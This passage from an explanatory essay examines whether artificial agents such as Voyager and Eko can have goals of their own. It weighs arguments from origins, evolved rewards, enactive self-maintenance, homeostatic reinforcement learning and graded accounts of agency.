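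The patient studies also suggest caution about agents that appear to manage their own time. Voyager's program requests a new task as soon as the last one ends, and Eko, the island agent, received a message from its scaffold whenever it stopped. These prompts work like the reminders that kept LG on his route. A fairer test would be a Minecraft version of the errands, in which the agent has several projects under way at once, a few appointments to keep, and no program to prompt it to move on.

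### The objection from origins

Even an agent that passed such a test would face a more basic objection. Suppose a goal is an agent's own only if the agent chose it by a standard that is also its own. An artificial agent's standard comes from a prompt, a reward function or training text, and people wrote all of these. On this view, no artificial agent has goals of its own, however freely it seems to act. That includes Eko, whose taste for bowling and constellations probably came from human writing.

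The argument may be too strong, because if a choice is one's own only when one also chose the standard behind it, and the standard behind that, and so on, then people have no goals of their own either. The philosopher Galen Strawson used a similar argument against human responsibility in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). People act as they do because of the way they are, he argued, so to be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would have to be responsible for the way they are. That would require an earlier choice, made by an earlier self for which they would also have to be responsible, and nobody can complete this series.

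### Evolution as the author of rewards

Work on reinforcement learning supports the comparison with people. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto asked what reward function evolution would give to a learning animal. They distinguished fitness, which measures how well a whole life went, from reward, which the animal learns from as it lives. The best reward function is

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

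Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r in an environment drawn at random from some range, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and histories. Evolution, or a researcher's search program, tries many reward functions and keeps the one that produces the highest average fitness.

In one of their simulations, an agent lived in a small world with two boxes and gained fitness only by eating. In one version, the boxes contained no food during the first half of its life, but the best reward function the search found still rewarded opening them. An agent with this reward opened empty boxes, much as a young animal plays, so it had learned to open them by the time food appeared. In another simulation, fitness depended on hunger alone, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The best reward function depended on thirst as well.

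A creature's wants can therefore differ from the standard that produced them. The agent that opens an empty box gains no fitness by doing so, and an animal that plays isn't trying to leave more offspring. If an animal's goals count as its own even though evolution shaped its rewards, then the fact that an engineer wrote a program's rewards is not enough to show that the program's goals aren't its own.

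This reply shows only that the two cases are alike in one respect. Strawson's reader could accept the comparison and conclude that neither animals nor programs have goals of their own. Singh, Lewis and Barto were also explaining how rewards arise, not what makes a goal one's own. They also chose the fitness function in their simulations.

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that designers intend particular results while evolution intends nothing. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who creates a human embryo in a universe with fixed laws, knowing that the man it becomes will perform a certain act thirty years later. Some philosophers conclude that the man does not act freely. Others think he is as free as anyone with the same character and reasons, because the goddess's plan doesn't change how he decides.

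A more useful difference is how closely a standard determines an agent's goals, whoever or whatever wrote it. Evolution gave people hunger, curiosity and a concern for what others think, but it did not specify that they should build cathedrals. People can also act against what evolution favoured, as when they use contraception. Voyager's designers left far less open. They supplied a short list of verbs for naming tasks and banned building a shelter.

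### Organisms that have to keep themselves alive

In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Froese and Ziemke reject the comparison with evolution for a different reason. They argue that an organism has goals because of how it exists, not because of what shaped its ancestors. A living cell uses nutrients to build its membrane and machinery, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that builds it. If this activity stops for long, the cell no longer exists. Sugar is therefore good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone judges them so.

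They set two conditions for a system to have purposes of its own. It must produce and maintain its own identity, which they call constitutive autonomy. It must also regulate its interactions with the world to stay within the limits it can survive, which they call adaptivity. An ordinary robot meets neither condition. It remains the same robot when someone switches it off, and whether it succeeds or fails matters only to the people who built or use it.

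Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also argue, in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), that goals come from the way organisms build and maintain themselves. They add that organisms find new uses for things, and that nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance. An engine block, for instance, can also hold down papers or crack a coconut. They conclude that algorithms cannot discover such uses in the way organisms do.

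Game worlds provide some evidence against this further claim. An Eko agent discovered the mid-jump throw, which the researchers had not known about, and the NetHack player trained with Motif found a use for hallucination that nobody had anticipated. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that the code already contained both possibilities. But the laws of physics arguably contain the possibility of cracking a coconut with an engine block in the same way, and in each case the use still had to be discovered. The argument about self-maintenance doesn't depend on this claim, and could be right even if programs often find new uses for things.

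### Agents with simulated needs

If goals come from having to stay alive, giving an agent a body with needs might give it goals of its own. Keramati and Gutkin described how to do this in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability* (2014). Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps quantities such as body temperature near a healthy level. Their agent has several internal quantities hᵢ, each with an ideal value hᵢ*, and its drive is its distance from the ideal. In a simple version,

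D = √Σᵢ(hᵢ* − hᵢ)²

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the ideal level is 10 for both energy and water, and the agent's energy is at 4 and its water at 7. Its drive is √(36 + 9), or about 6.7. A meal that adds 3 to energy reduces the drive to about 4.2, for a reward of about 2.5. A drink that adds 3 to water reduces it only to 6, for a reward of about 0.7. The agent therefore has more reason to eat. If its energy were already at 10 and its water still at 7, the same meal would move it away from the ideal, and the reward would be about −1.2.

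A designer doesn't have to decide how many drinks a meal is worth, because the answer changes with the state of the body. The formula is therefore one way to rank different kinds of goals. Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an agent that discounts later rewards earns the most reward by keeping its body as close as possible to the ideal over time.

The designers still choose the quantities and their ideal values. An engineer could set the ideal energy level as low as 2, and the agent would learn to starve itself just as well. A real animal couldn't survive with an arbitrary set point like this. A stricter simulation could end the episode when energy reaches zero, as NetHack does when a hero starves. But the character's death usually leaves the learning program and its network weights intact, and the program may even learn from the failure.

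This test therefore does not refute Froese and Ziemke's argument. A simulated need can make behaviour more lifelike without making the program's existence depend on that behaviour. A machine that really could perish would be a harder case for the argument. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Man and Damasio propose robots made of soft, easily damaged materials that would have to look after themselves. Such a robot could satisfy the condition of adaptivity, since its survival would depend on what it did. But it would not satisfy constitutive autonomy unless it also made and repaired its own body.

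The argument does not easily explain some human goals either. People go on hunger strike and start cathedrals that they won't live to see finished, and these goals seem to be among the most clearly their own. A defender can say that people maintain other identities besides a living body, such as a way of life or membership of a movement, and Froese and Ziemke allow for identity at more than one level. But if a way of life counts, it is less obvious why an artificial agent could not maintain something similar, such as the files that carried Eko's knowledge from one hour to the next.

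Self-maintenance is also not enough for choosing goals. A bacterium that swims towards sugar maintains itself, but it doesn't weigh sugar against anything else or consider whether it should want sugar. EVR's body maintained itself even while his plans failed. Froese and Ziemke may have explained how anything can matter to a creature, but choosing among the things that matter requires further abilities.

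### Agency in degrees

Some philosophers therefore think agency comes in several forms and degrees. Patrick Butlin's case for this view starts with a comparison of reinforcement learning and supervised learning in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). In supervised learning, a system learns to give the right output for each separate input. An image classifier's label, for example, has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner's actions change what it will face later, and training makes it sensitive to those effects. It learns to do things because of what they lead to, which is a reasonable minimum for having a goal.

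Butlin adds a second level in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024). Some systems use a model of their environment to search through the possible results of their actions before they act. Butlin argues that these systems can act for reasons in a modest sense, because they choose an action based on the outcome they expect from it.

The best argument for this approach is that it distinguishes cases that an all-or-nothing test would group together. A thermostat, a bacterium, a toddler and an adult all respond to their surroundings in ways that tend towards some result, and there is no single point at which goals begin. Children gain control over their aims gradually, often with help from adults. A test that required complete independence would exclude the child, while one that accepted any self-correcting device would not distinguish the child from the thermostat.

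However, Butlin's levels don't measure freedom in choosing goals. AlphaZero searches ahead through possible moves, so on Butlin's account it acts for reasons, although its only final goal is to win. DreamerV3, which plays Minecraft, also has a world model, but uses it in training and does not search ahead during play. By this measure, AlphaZero is more of an agent than DreamerV3, even though chess is a far narrower world than Minecraft. How well an agent pursues a goal and how freely it chooses that goal can vary independently.

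Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) allows for this by giving each system a profile instead of a single rank. The profile covers how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. This may replace the original question with five others rather than answer it, but those five are easier to investigate. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had earlier proposed that people differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires move them to act. His idea suggests another dimension that is especially relevant to goals, which is whether the agent can assess its own standard and change it.

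### What each view makes of a Voyager proposal

One of the tasks in Xie's slides about Voyager was to hunt a cow. Suppose the agent has completed twenty tasks, its hunger bar is low, and a cow is nearby. GPT-4 notes the hunger in its written reasoning and proposes killing the cow.

Someone who raises the objection from origins will trace the proposal to people. The designers wrote the ultimate goal of discovering many things and included "Kill" among the sample verbs. Other people wrote the Minecraft guides from which GPT-4 learned that cows provide beef. On this view, the proposal is a more specific version of the designers' goal.

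The comparison with evolution weakens that conclusion, because a hungry hunter did not choose to want food either. But the comparison fits Voyager less well than it fits a reinforcement learner. Voyager has no reward function, and GPT-4 receives Voyager's hunger level as a number in a description. That number may influence what GPT-4 proposes, but it doesn't act like the drives Simon described, which keep growing until they interrupt whatever the person is doing.

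On Froese and Ziemke's account, the hunger belongs to a character in a game. If the character starves, it revives with its belongings and GPT-4 runs exactly as before, so the beef does not benefit the model that proposed getting it. Adding Keramati and Gutkin's reward might make the system look for food more reliably, but on this account the food would still not benefit the model.

The answer is mixed on Butlin's account. GPT-4 learned mostly by predicting text, which is supervised learning. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this rewarded good answers, not successful hunting. But Voyager as a whole tries a program, observes the result, revises the program and stores it if it works. GPT-4 also writes out what the cow would provide before the agent acts, which is at least a loose form of looking ahead. There is therefore a fair case that Voyager pursues the cow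 as a goal, but a much weaker one that it set the standard that made the cow worth pursuing.

Researchers could test part of this answer by presenting GPT-4 with the same cow and task history but a full hunger bar. If it proposed the hunt just as often, hunger would have played no part in the choice, even if its written reasoning cited hunger. They could also delete the ultimate goal from the prompt and see whether the agent still looked for food. In the original system, the agent cannot permanently drop that goal because the program puts it at the top of every request for a new task.
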